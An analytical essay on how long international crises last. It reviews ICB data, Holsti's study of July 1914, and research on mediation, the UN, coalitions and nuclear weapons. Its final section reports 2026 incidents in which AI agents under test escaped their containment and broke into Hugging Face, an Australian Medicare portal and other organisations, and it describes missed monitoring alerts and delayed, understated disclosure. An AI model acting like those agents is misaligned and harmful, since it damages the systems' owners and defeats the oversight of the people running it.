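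The Serbian prime minister, Nikola Pašić, was away campaigning and returned the next morning, after almost a quarter of the time had passed. He handed over the reply minutes before the deadline. It accepted most of the demands but refused to let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in Serbia's investigation of the murder. The Austro-Hungarian envoy broke off relations at once and left on the 6.30 train.

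The short deadline was deliberate. Most of the leaders in Vienna wanted a war with Serbia and had written demands they expected it to reject. They had also waited until the French president was leaving Russia, so that French and Russian leaders could not discuss the ultimatum in person. The other great powers received copies on 24 July, and Austria-Hungary refused a Russian request for more time.

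ICB's rules give these estimates for four of the governments.

| State | Trigger | Major response | Response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austria-Hungary | 28 June: assassination | 23 July: ultimatum | 26 |
| Serbia | 23 July: ultimatum | 25 July: reply and mobilisation | 3 |
| Russia | 24 July: news of the ultimatum | 30 July: general mobilisation | 7 |
| Germany | 31 July: news of Russia's mobilisation | 1 August: mobilisation and declaration of war | 2 |

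After the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914, Austria-Hungary took 25 days to send Serbia an ultimatum, then gave it two days to reply. Even if the response is dated to 19 July, when ministers approved the final text, it still took three weeks. Germany then set shorter deadlines, giving Russia 12 hours on 31 July to halt its mobilisation and Belgium 12 hours on 2 August to let German troops through.

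Some deadlines in the ICB period were at least as harsh. In March 1939 Hitler told the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, in the middle of the night that German troops would cross the border at six in the morning, and Hácha signed his country's surrender before four. Brecher and Wilkenfeld use this case to illustrate inaction as a major response. None of the 80 variables in the Version 4 actor file records the length of an adversary's deadline. Adding one would help by showing directly how much time governments had in such cases.

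### Holsti's study of July 1914

*The 1914 Case* (Ole Holsti, 1965) uses published diplomatic papers from Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia, France and Britain to study, as one of its main subjects, how time pressure affects leaders. Holsti expected that as stress rose, leaders would mention time more often as a factor in their decisions and think more about the immediate future than the distant one. He also studied how they saw their own options and those of their allies and enemies, and how messages flowed between them.

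His method was content analysis, which means counting statements of a defined kind in a set of texts. The steps for the first hypothesis were as follows:

1. Coders marked the passages in which leaders treated time as a factor in their decisions.
2. Holsti divided the weeks from 27 June to 4 August into twelve periods with about the same volume of documents, so the early periods are longer than the late ones.
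3. He ranked the periods by how often time came up, after adjusting the counts.
4. He compared the periods before 29 July with those from 29 July onwards, using the Mann–Whitney test.

The test statistic, *U*, counts the pairs in which a late period ranks below an early one. For example, if five of the twelve periods are late and all five rank above the other seven, *U* is 0. There are 792 ways to choose five periods out of twelve, so chance alone would produce that result one time in 792.

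Time did become a more prominent concern in the last week of the crisis, and leaders looked less far ahead. In early July an Austro-Hungarian diplomat, Count Hoyos, had argued that time was working against the empire, a worry about the coming years. By 29 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was warning Germany that if Britain had to intervene, "the decision would have to be very rapid".

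Leaders also tended to think that they had few choices while their opponents had many. Kaiser Wilhelm told the tsar that the tsar could still avert disaster. Grey wrote that mediation could begin as soon as Germany chose to start it, while the kaiser thought Grey could calm the crisis by telling France and Russia not to mobilise. Governments that expect to be blamed for a war have a motive to make such claims, so Holsti checked the documents that officials wrote only for their own colleagues and found much the same pattern.

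No army in 1914 could cripple another with a single sudden attack, but Holsti found that in the last week of the crisis leaders increasingly believed their enemies could and would. On 25 July the tsar approved a list of forces to mobilise and added the Baltic fleet by hand. None of his ministers pointed out that Germany would see this as hostile. The kaiser ordered his fleet home, arguing that Russian torpedo boats could close the straits out of the Baltic within sixteen hours.

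Holsti concluded that a government whose weapons allow it to wait will do so only if its leaders think waiting is better than acting now and believe the enemy thinks so too. In 1914 the military plans discouraged waiting. When the kaiser tried at the last minute to send the army only against Russia, his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, answered that it could advance only according to the plan.

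### What the comparison with Cuba shows

Holsti later compared 1914 with October 1962. American leaders also felt short of time, because Soviet crews were finishing the missile sites, but they tried to gain time for both sides. Kennedy moved the blockade line closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev longer to think before Soviet ships reached it. The comparison suggests that leaders can reduce time pressure if they notice it.

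That is encouraging, but two cases are weak evidence. The governments of 1962 had nuclear weapons, two of them did most of the bargaining, and Kennedy had the example of 1914 in mind because he had recently read Barbara Tuchman's book about it, *The Guns of August*. Any of these could explain the better outcome. Kennedy also had nearly a week before his opponent knew there was a crisis, which Pašić did not.

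The statistical result for 1914 is weaker than odds of one in 792 would suggest. The Mann–Whitney test assumes independent observations, but the twelve periods are successive parts of one crisis, and anything that rose steadily through July would pass the test. The test also uses the date as a stand-in for stress instead of measuring stress separately. Leaders may have mentioned time more often in the last week simply because they could see they had less of it. That doesn't show that time pressure led them to decide badly.

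Holsti cited a contrary view from the sociologist Theodore Abel, who argued in 1941 that governments weigh their chances carefully and decide on war long before fighting starts. Many historians would say this fits Vienna, where ministers chose their course in early July, weeks before the fighting began. It fits Grey less well, because he was still looking for a mediator in late July and the cabinet in London was divided until the beginning of August. Time pressure may therefore better explain how a war between two states became a European one than why it began.

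Research outside these two cases also supports the view that hurry does harm. *Crisis Management* (1975), a review of psychological and sociological research, lists the negative effects of time pressure among about fifteen well-supported findings, and describes the evidence on another twenty-three subjects as insufficient or contradictory. But experiments on time pressure usually test volunteers in a laboratory, with little at stake and no staff to help them. A foreign ministry with contingency plans may handle a short deadline better than these volunteers, or worse if its plans offer only one option, as Moltke's did.

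ICB's own case studies are better evidence. Brecher (2018), in *A Century of Crisis and Conflict in the International System*, used 29 of them to test hypotheses about time pressure, stress and behaviour, from Ethiopia's decisions in 1935–36 to the crises over North Korea's nuclear programme. His graduate students wrote 14 of the 29, and all the studies apply his model of crisis behaviour, so they are easy to compare but not independent of the theory they test. Each follows a single government before, during and after its period of greatest stress, so readers can compare how the same leaders behaved when they had more time and when they had less. This avoids some of the problems of comparing leaders from different countries and periods, such as Kennedy and the kaiser.

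## What has made crises shorter or longer?

Political scientists have used the ICB data to test several explanations of why some crises end within a week and others last a year. They have looked at mediators, the United Nations, military coalitions, nuclear weapons and the moves governments make during a crisis. Each test compares crises that had some feature, such as a mediator, with crises that did not. This comparison misleads if mediators tend to be involved in crises that would have been long anyway, and every factor listed here has a similar problem.

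### Why mediated crises look long

Suppose there are 100 crises. Half are easy and last 20 days, and half are hard and last 200. Each day a crisis lasts, there is a 1 per cent chance that a mediator arrives, but mediators have no effect.

| | Mediated | Not mediated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20-day crises | 9 | 41 |
| 200-day crises | 43 | 7 |
| Average length | 169 days | 46 days |

Mediated crises last more than three times as long on average as unmediated ones because long crises give mediators more days on which to step in, not because mediation prolongs them.

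Now suppose mediators halve whatever time a crisis has left when they arrive. The average for mediated crises falls to about 114 days, which is still two and a half times the average for unmediated ones. Comparing the two averages can therefore make mediation seem to prolong crises even when it shortens them.

Real mediators do not enter crises at random, which adds further biases. *Democratic Third Parties, Conflict Intensity, and International Mediation* (2021) treats it as well established that more difficult conflicts attract more mediation, which makes mediation appear to lengthen crises. But *Pain, pressure and political cover* (Beardsley 2010) argues that a leader may also want a mediator as political cover for a concession that voters will dislike. Such a leader may be almost ready to settle, so mediation would appear to shorten a crisis that would have ended soon anyway. Nobody can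 tell in advance which bias is stronger.

### Mediation in real crises and in simulated ones

Third parties mediated 30 per cent of ICB crises between 1918 and 1996, according to a count that Fey and Ramsay cite in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute*.

In *Mediating International Crises* (2003), Wilkenfeld, Young and colleagues compared mediated and unmediated crises in the ICB data and ran simulated crises with volunteers. In the historical data, mediated crises more often ended in compromise and in formal agreements, and tension between the states tended to stay lower in the long run. The finding that mediated crises were shorter came from the simulations, where volunteers with a mediator also reached agreement more often and were happier with the outcome.

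The study's experiment is therefore the wrong half to cite as evidence that mediators have shortened real crises. But it has an advantage over the historical data, because the researchers choose which negotiations get a mediator and can do so before anyone knows how long a negotiation will take. When they do, the mechanism in the table of 100 crises cannot operate.

For their later book, also called *Mediating International Crises*, Wilkenfeld, Young and colleagues (2006) used a simulated crisis between Ecuador and Peru, two countries that have fought over their border several times. Unlike a real president, a volunteer playing the president of Peru has no army on alert and no election to lose. The simulated crisis can also last only as long as the volunteers are available, so the experiment can show that a mediator speeds up talks, but not how many days that would save in a real crisis.

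The book distinguishes three approaches to mediation. A facilitator helps the parties communicate, a formulator drafts possible agreements, and a manipulator uses sanctions or rewards. By these definitions, Qatar was a facilitator when it carried messages to Iran in June 2025. In the 2003 study, manipulation was more likely than facilitation to produce a good result.

In *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (2006), Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues compared the three mediation styles in the ICB crises of 1918 to 2001. Manipulation did most to bring about a formal agreement and ease the crisis, while facilitation did most to reduce tension lastingly. This is plausible because a state that signs for a reward may lose interest once it has received the reward, whereas a state that has learned what its opponent will accept keeps that knowledge.

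Beardsley (2008) argued in *Agreement without peace* that mediation helps the parties reach a settlement in the short run, but that as the mediator's influence fades, the agreement may turn out less durable than one they would have reached on their own. This can distort measures of crisis length. Suppose two states would have settled by themselves after 100 days. Instead, a mediator gets them to sign an agreement after 60 days, it collapses two years later, and a second crisis lasts another 60 days. ICB would record two crises averaging 60 days, which looks like an improvement, although the states spent 120 days in crisis instead of 100.

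### The United Nations and the ways a crisis can end

*UN intervention and the duration of international crises* (Beardsley, 2012) examines how crises end as well as how soon, while most studies examine only whether something makes them end sooner. It combines the ICB data with a new dataset of UN activity, and distinguishes four kinds of UN action (assurance, diplomatic engagement, military involvement and intimidation) and three endings (compromise, victory for one side and stalemate).

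His method, a competing-risks model, assigns a crisis separate chances of ending in compromise, victory or stalemate on any given day. The hazard rate, the chance that the crisis ends at all that day, is the sum of the three. An action by the UN can raise one of these chances and lower another.

In an invented example, each day a crisis has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending in compromise, a 0.4 per cent chance of ending in victory and a 0.3 per cent chance of ending in stalemate. The total is 1.2 per cent, so the crisis lasts 83 days on average. If UN troops arrive and halve the chance of victory, the total falls to 1 per cent and the average rises to 100 days. The troops have made the crisis longer by doing their job of stopping one side from overrunning the other. If UN diplomats also triple the chance of stalemate, the total rises to 1.6 per cent and the average falls to about 63 days.

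Broadly, Beardsley found that UN military involvement reduced the risk that one side would win, and that diplomatic engagement made a compromise more likely in the long run. Stalemates came substantially sooner when the UN used both. But troops could also make compromise less urgent, presumably because neither side feared defeat as much. Governments could enter UN talks insincerely, and diplomatic engagement increased the risk of a one-sided victory as time went on. Assurance and simple intimidation did not work well.

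There is therefore no simple answer to whether the UN shortens crises. Whether a quicker stalemate counts as a success is also debatable, because it stops the danger for now but leaves the dispute unresolved.

The UN also chooses which crises to act in. Beardsley and Schmidt (2012), in *Following the Flag or Following the Charter*, compared two explanations of where it puts its resources. The UN may act where the threat to international peace is greatest, or where the five veto-holding members of the Security Council have private interests. Under either explanation, its choice is not random with respect to how long crises last. Beardsley's study of duration used matching, which compares each crisis that had UN action with a similar crisis that did not. This removes recorded differences, such as the number of states involved, but not unrecorded ones, such as how badly a president privately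 wanted a way out.

Another study of ICB crises, Chiba and Johnson's analysis of 255 two-sided crises, found little evidence that involvement by the UN or other international organisations made crises shorter or longer. In a simple model, crises with such involvement were about 39 per cent longer, but the result was only marginally significant. In a model that also explained why coalitions formed, the difference shrank to about 11 per cent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Involvement did make a coalition more likely, so it may have affected length only through coalitions. However, the study measured involvement with a single yes-or-no variable, which treats peacekeepers and press statements alike, and Beardsley's results suggest they have different effects.

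The most recent work on the UN does not settle the matter because it is about civil wars. *UN Peacekeeping Stance and Civil Conflict Duration* (Pan, 2026) is a master's thesis that Beardsley supervised. A peacekeeping force between two governments with a recognised border has a different job from one among several armed groups in the same country.

### Coalitions

Chiba and Johnson studied whether crises last longer when states band together. They used political scientist Scott Wolford's definition of a coalition as two or more states that threaten to use force together against another state. An existing alliance or sympathy alone doesn't count. By this definition, 54 of their 255 crises involved a coalition.

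Researchers expected coalitions to slow crises down for two reasons. First, the members have to bargain with each other before they can bargain with their opponent. When the Soviet Union demanded in 1958 that the Western powers withdraw their forces from West Berlin, those powers needed several rounds of talks to agree on a reply. Second, the opponent has a harder job because it has to work out what each member will accept and how the members will combine their views. In the Berlin case, Soviet leaders had to consider the American, French, British and West German governments.

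The raw averages fit this argument, since crises with a coalition lasted 241 days and crises without one lasted 120. But partners want something in return for joining, so a government may seek them only when it cares a great deal about the issue and expects a long struggle. In that case, the expected length would have led to the coalition, and the averages would overstate how much coalitions lengthen crises. The averages could also understate the effect if potential partners avoid hard cases and join only the crises that look easy to win.

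Chiba and Johnson dealt with this in four steps.

1. They split crises into phases with and without a coalition, as mentioned earlier. This matters a lot, because 31 of the 54 coalitions joined a crisis that was already under way.
2. They compared crises within the same long-running conflict, such as one Arab–Israeli crisis with another. About 61 per cent of the crises belonged to one of 29 such conflicts.
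3. They allowed for the involvement of international organisations and for the military balance between the two sides.
4. They estimated two equations together, one for whether a coalition forms and one for how long the crisis lasts, and let the unexplained parts of the two be correlated.

The fourth step needs a variable that makes a coalition more likely but has no other influence on length. They used the number of neighbours, counting countries that share a land border with one of the disputing sides or lie within 400 miles across water. Nearby states can send troops more easily than distant ones.

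Suppose, as a simplified example, that coalitions form in 30 per cent of crises in crowded regions and 10 per cent of crises in empty ones, and that crises in crowded regions last 30 days longer on average. For every hundred crises, crowded regions then have 20 more coalitions and 3,000 more days of crisis. If neighbours affect duration only through coalitions, each coalition adds 150 days. The researcher can estimate this without directly comparing crises that had coalitions with crises that didn't, and so avoids the question of why governments formed them.

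| Estimate | Without a coalition | With a coalition | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw averages | 120 days | 241 days | 121 days |
| Model of length alone | 128 days | 384 days | 256 days (114 to 458) |
| Joint model of coalitions and length | 12 days | 296 days | 284 days (163 to 488) |

The unexplained parts of the two equations had a correlation of −0.84, which means that coalitions tended to form in crises that would otherwise have been short. Correcting for this selection made the estimated effect larger, contrary to the sceptical argument. The result held when Chiba and Johnson dropped the two crises that lasted more than 1,000 days, and also when they dropped the Gulf War of 1990–91 and the Kosovo crisis of 1999, each of which had a coalition of 11 members.

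The figure of 284 days is hard to accept because it starts from a baseline of 12 days, while the 201 crises that never had a coalition lasted 120 days on average. Selection can explain only a little of that gap. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, it should make crises without coalitions about a fifth longer than the baseline, or 14 days. Starting from 120 days instead also gives an implausible result. The joint model implies that a coalition multiplies the length by about 25, which would make the average more than eight years, twice as long as the longest crisis in the sample. The tripling in the simpler model is more believable, although that model does less to account for selection.

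Chiba and Johnson's treatment of neighbours is also open to question. They argue that once a state has joined, its location no longer affects how long the crisis lasts. That seems reasonable for states that join, but a neighbour can prolong a crisis without joining a coalition, for instance by arming one side or sheltering its fighters, and a crowded region has more neighbours who might do so. If that happens often, the joint model attributes to coalitions some of the crisis length that neighbours caused.

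Part of the effect comes from ICB's rule that a crisis ends when the last government calms down. A crisis with a coalition normally involves at least three governments, while one without may involve only two. In the simple model of independent governments used earlier, a third participant makes the average crisis 22 per cent longer. That would turn 120 days into about 147, so the rule leaves most of the gap to 241 days unexplained.

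Two further results are useful to a government choosing coalition partners. Going from two members to three added about 80 days (interval 28 to 156). Coalitions built around a single major power were not significantly quicker than others, perhaps because smaller partners worth recruiting have to be consulted and don't simply follow the leader.

### Nuclear weapons

In *Winning with the bomb*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) found that ICB crises from 1945 to 2000 were substantially shorter when a nuclear state faced a non-nuclear one than when neither side had nuclear weapons. The nuclear state was also more likely to prevail.

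Their explanation rests on expected costs. A government in a crisis weighs what it might gain by holding out against what holding out might cost. The expected cost of a full-scale war is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do:

expected cost = *p* × *C*

An opponent facing a higher expected cost should be readier to back down or settle, which should shorten the crisis. A nuclear arsenal raises the cost of a war, *C*, but it also lowers the probability of one, *p*, because everyone is more careful when a war could be nuclear and because a threat to destroy a country over a fishing dispute isn't credible. The expected cost, *p* × *C*, could therefore rise or fall.

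Suppose a conventional war would do 100 units of damage and has a 10 per cent chance of happening, so its expected damage is 10 units. A war with a nuclear power would do 10,000 units. If caution cuts the chance of that war to 1 per cent, the expected damage is 100 units, and the non-nuclear state has a much stronger reason to settle than it would against a conventional opponent. If caution cuts the chance to 0.05 per cent, the expected damage is 5 units, and the state can hold out more comfortably. Beardsley and Asal concluded that theory alone could not settle which effect is stronger, so they turned to the data and found evidence that the higher damage usually outweighs the lower probability.

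The theory also explains why nuclear states did better against non-nuclear opponents than against other nuclear states. When both sides have nuclear weapons, each stands to lose more, and neither has an obvious reason to give way first.

A shorter crisis of this kind is not necessarily a better one. *Leveraging Nuclear Strength*, Game Theory 101's teaching summary of the study, suggests that non-nuclear states may hurry to end the crisis before it can become nuclear, and concede more to do so.

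Ordinary military strength is the obvious alternative explanation. Most states with nuclear weapons also have large armies and rich economies, and a small country might give in quickly to the United States for those reasons alone. Chiba and Johnson's data partly support this. In their joint model, a crisis in which one side had nearly all the military capability lasted about 55 per cent as long as one between equals. The estimate is only just statistically significant, and the capability index does not count nuclear weapons. Beardsley and Asal's analysis controls for other factors, but it is difficult to separate the effect of nuclear weapons from that of the power that usually comes with them, because only a handful of states have ever had them.

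Another difficulty is that their observations are not independent. They used directed dyads, which are pairs of states seen from one side at a time, so the United States facing Cuba is a different observation from Cuba facing the United States. A crisis with several participants contributes many such pairs. The Cuban missile crisis could supply both an asymmetric pair (the United States and Cuba) and a symmetric one (the United States and the Soviet Union). Its length depended on all three governments, and Cuba, the only one without nuclear weapons, held up the settlement in November.

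Nuclear weapons may also affect which crises happen. A weak state that fears a nuclear power may avoid confronting it except over something vital, so the crises that do occur would be unusually hard to end. A companion study, *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal 2009), accounted for two possible selection effects of this sort. It found that opponents of nuclear states were more restrained in using violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. This is only weak evidence that nuclear weapons don't change which kinds of crises occur, because the mix could change while the number stayed the same.

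Researchers also disagree about whether nuclear weapons are on leaders' minds at all. The chapter *Standoffs*, on nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining, observes that states have rarely coupled a demand with an explicit threat to use nuclear weapons, and cites Beardsley and Asal among those who think that possession alone is enough. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, reject the idea that every crisis involving a nuclear state is a nuclear crisis. The *Mayaguez* affair of 1975 fits the statistical pattern, since it set a nuclear power against a non-nuclear state and lasted three days. But the pressure on the Cambodian leaders came from American aircraft sinking their boats. If many of the short crises are like this one, the pattern is real but nuclear weapons don't explain it.

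Newer studies mostly address different questions. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that nuclear superiority should have only a limited role in bargaining between nuclear rivals, and that limited conventional success can sometimes coerce one of them. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (February 2026) attributes the mixed results on nuclear weapons and conflict to a neglect of indirect conflicts, which datasets of this kind leave out. Neither re-estimates how long crises last, so the 2009 result appears to have been neither confirmed nor overturned.

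The length of a crisis may affect nuclear danger, as well as the other way around. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* presents a formal model in which a state's conventional forces affect how long a conflict lasts, and therefore how likely an accidental nuclear exchange is. If leaders understand this, they have a reason to finish quickly that grows with every extra week. This is theory, though, not a test on crisis data.

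### What the events inside a crisis predict

Mediation, coalitions and nuclear weapons are features of all or much of a crisis, while the 2024 study by Douglass and colleagues examines individual moves. Its model forecasts how many steps remain in ICB's summary of a crisis, where a step is a sentence that reports an event.

Coders built the underlying dataset, ICBe, by reading each summary sentence by sentence and recording who thought, said or did what to whom. Douglass and colleagues added events that a large language model had coded from the same text. They kept a detail only if two human experts, or one expert and the model, had reported it. This raised the number of observations from 9,358 to 15,487.

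The forecasting model's input is then a list of 140 kinds of behaviour and details, each with the number of steps since it last occurred. A threat in the current sentence scores 0, a mobilisation two sentences earlier scores 2, and anything that has not happened scores 100. A large collection of decision trees uses these numbers to predict the steps remaining, and a standard technique divides each prediction into the contributions of the separate behaviours. If an ultimatum adds steps to the forecast, it counts as a sign of a longer crisis.

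| Signs that much of the crisis remains | Signs that it is nearly over |
| --- | --- |
| A new military alliance | A surrender, retreat or withdrawal |
| An ultimatum | An offer without conditions |
| Breaking off negotiations | Mediation |
| A declaration of war | Battles and attacks |
| A change of political leadership | A large gain in territory |

The model's forecast for the Cuban missile crisis, for example, began at 10 steps, close to its baseline for any crisis. It fell as the summary reported withdrawals and mediation, and rose again when Soviet forces shot down the U-2. It dropped sharply only after the formal agreement.

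The most surprising result is that violence is linked to a crisis nearing its end. Douglass and colleagues think this fits the bargaining theory of war, in which states fight partly because they disagree about who would win. A decisive battle shows both sides who would win, which leaves them less to argue about. A new alliance has the opposite effect because it makes the balance of power harder to judge.

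Douglass and colleagues found less support for two older theories. According to deterrence theory, threats and shows of force should shorten a crisis by making the opponent back down, while according to the spiral model they should lengthen it by provoking retaliation. Ultimatums and mobilisations did go with longer crises, which seems to fit the spiral model, but attacks went with shorter ones, which doesn't. Most often, the researchers saw states copying each other, escalating when the other side escalated and easing off when it eased off.

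None of this shows that an attack shortens a crisis or that an ultimatum lengthens one. Douglass and colleagues make the same point, using mediation as their example. Mediators may arrive when the parties are already looking for a way out, in which case the crisis would end soon with or without them.

The summaries may also distort what the model learns about mediation, because their writers may describe mediation efforts near the end of the text regardless of when they took place. A mediator who worked from the second week to the tenth month could then appear in the second-to-last sentence, and the model would learn to associate mediation with a crisis that is about to end. Douglass and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest dating the efforts separately to check it.

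Some of the other signals are close to true by definition. A surrender, for example, predicts the end of a crisis because it usually is the end. The strongest signs of a long crisis, such as an alliance, are more informative because they don't by definition mean that much of the crisis remains. The alliance result also agrees with Chiba and Johnson's result on coalitions, but this is weaker support than it seems, because formal alliances and coalitions differ and both studies use the same ICB crises.

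In their results, Douglass and colleagues list a third party's entry into a war among the signs of a longer crisis, but in their discussion they list it among the events that may shock a crisis into ending quickly. Both could be true of different wars, since a new participant can give one side the advantage or restore the balance. Until someone separates these cases, a third party's entry is not a sound basis for advice.

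A crisis that ends in violence may also be less settled than the data suggest. Douglass and colleagues point out that defeated states can regroup and find another way to attack, starting a new crisis with the same opponent some years later. The first crisis is still recorded as having zero steps remaining. The number of steps remaining is the right measure for an official who wants to know whether the present emergency is nearly over, and correlations are enough to estimate it. But an official deciding whether to send a mediator or an ultimatum needs to know what would happen under each choice, which the model cannot estimate.

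## How long have real AI incidents taken, from the act to the first talks between governments?

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. Several times in 2026, agents that were being trained or tested broke into other people's computers, which their developers had not intended. These incidents are the closest thing to a record of AI emergencies, although most seem to have done little lasting damage.

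ICB starts its clock when a state's leaders perceive a threat, which in most of its cases happens soon after the threatening act. An intrusion can stay secret for months, so timing one properly takes six dates:

1. the act itself, from the first break-in to the last;
2. detection, when somebody notices that something is wrong;
3. attribution, when somebody establishes whose system did it;
4. notice, when the affected government hears of it;
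5. disclosure, when the public hears of it;
6. the first exchange between governments about it.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests | US government websites | UK Department for Work and Pensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act | 11–13 July | 19 June | From April | Summer | Late November |
| Detection | 13–16 July | By 12 August | By 30 July | By 25 September | Late November |
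| Attribution | 20 July | By 12 August | By 30 July | By 25 September, in part | AI's role announced by 1 December |
| Notice to the government | OpenAI has named no agency | 10 September | Victims unnamed | By 25 September | The government was the victim |
| Disclosure | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September | 30 July | 25 September | By 1 December |
| Exchange between governments | None known | Speech at the United Nations, 24 September | None known | None known | None known |

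The Australian dates are in Australian time, which is a day ahead of the American date for much of the day.

### Hugging Face: nine days to find the attacker

In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models could hack, including a research model it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents running on these models reached the public internet on 8 July and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data.

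Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out from start to finish. The company did not name the operator. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker as unidentified.

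OpenAI found out almost by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led its staff to investigate odd activity on OpenAI's own systems, but they did not connect it with the break-in at Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, contacted the company again and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in (Simon Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

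OpenAI identified its own agents nine days after the attack began and seven days after it ended. It told the public on 21 July, a date Senator Richard Blumenthal repeats in a letter to the company (Blumenthal 2026). If OpenAI's staff had not contacted Hugging Face about the credentials, identifying the agents might have taken much longer.

The nine-day figure also depends on counting from when the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had been breaking its rules for weeks before that. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed an agent going online without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. In response to a second alert on 5 July, the company took a compromised system offline, but the tests resumed on 7 July and agents got out again the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals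 could have led to a faster response. Counting from the 27 June alert, it took 23 days to work out what was happening.

Outside experts have checked only part of this chronology. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, for an independent analysis, and both their report and OpenAI's were published on 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited their analysis to 7–13 July. That period includes the attack but not the missed alerts or the attribution, so the dates for those come mainly from OpenAI. The company has little reason to invent alerts that embarrass it, but it could have left others out.

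After identifying the agents, OpenAI needed time to stop them. It blocked the test on 20 July, shut down the known work on that family of models by the 23rd, and ended the research model's training on the 25th. On the 29th it shut down one more version it had overlooked.

It is unclear when the US government first heard from OpenAI. A congressional letter published by Rep. Casar's office criticizes the company for naming no agency when asked whether it had shared information about the incident with law enforcement or any other agency. But any official could have read about the attack three days after it ended, because Hugging Face, the victim, had noticed the intrusion and published a post about it.

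### The Medicare portal: 83 days before an email

OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. In the early morning of 19 June, the model's agent got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agency Services Australia runs the portal, and nobody in Australia noticed the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

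| Interval | Australian dates | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrusion to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June–12 August | 54 |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email | 12 August–10 September | 29 |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 10–19 September | 9 |
| Prime minister's office to the public | 19–24 September | 5 |
| Whole period | 19 June–24 September | 97 |

The intrusion took place at about four or five in the morning, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Counting from that date to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days, but the interval is 83 days within one time zone. By the curve fitted earlier to two-sided ICB crises, about 56 per cent of crises would have ended in that time.

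The first 54 days are easier to excuse than the next 29, when OpenAI already had an account of what its model had done. The company found the intrusion while reviewing billions of training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. The tabled documents show only that its security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, so it may have known a little sooner. OpenAI apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September.

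OpenAI sent the notice at 2.42 a.m. to an address where the public can report security flaws, and Services Australia's staff opened it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of it until 19 September. By then government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they did.

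The email also understated what had happened. OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company said the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, though no individual patient records. It also listed activity at three other Australian public bodies, in health and crime statistics. The date a government is notified may therefore be earlier than the date it receives an accurate account.

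An ICB coder would ignore most of the 97 days, because the earliest possible trigger came three months after the intrusion, on 19 September, when the news reached the prime minister's office. If Australian leaders' alarm had eased by 29 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese responded calmly to OpenAI's apology, the episode would have lasted ten days. The intrusion itself took about an hour, and more than three months passed between it and Albanese's response.

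### The other incidents

The Hugging Face attack led developers to look back through their records. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April, so the earliest came three to four months before the disclosure. Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* describes the tests as misconfigured and the organisations as unnamed. OpenAI reported on 4 August that two outside testing partners had found models acting beyond the intended limits of their tests (OpenAI 2026). The Russian news site The Insider reports in *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* that a Google Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during testing in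 May. It counts Google as at least the fourth large developer to admit such an intrusion in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

These lags are not independent, because several incidents from the spring and early summer came to light in the weeks after 20 July, when companies started looking. An intrusion in April would therefore have a lag of about three months, and one in June a shorter lag, however skilled the investigators were. If developers now monitor their agents continuously, as OpenAI has promised to do, future lags could be far shorter.

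Outsiders sometimes forced disclosure. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported on 4 September that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company already knew what had happened, so the delay had much more to do with its choice about disclosure than with difficulty detecting the incident.

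On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used American government websites in unexpected ways during the summer. They collected public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, and posted some of it elsewhere online. They also used data from the Census Bureau. The research lab Transluce reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. According to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026), Transluce also found activity aimed at other federal and state agencies that it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI. For those agencies, the third clock was still running more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

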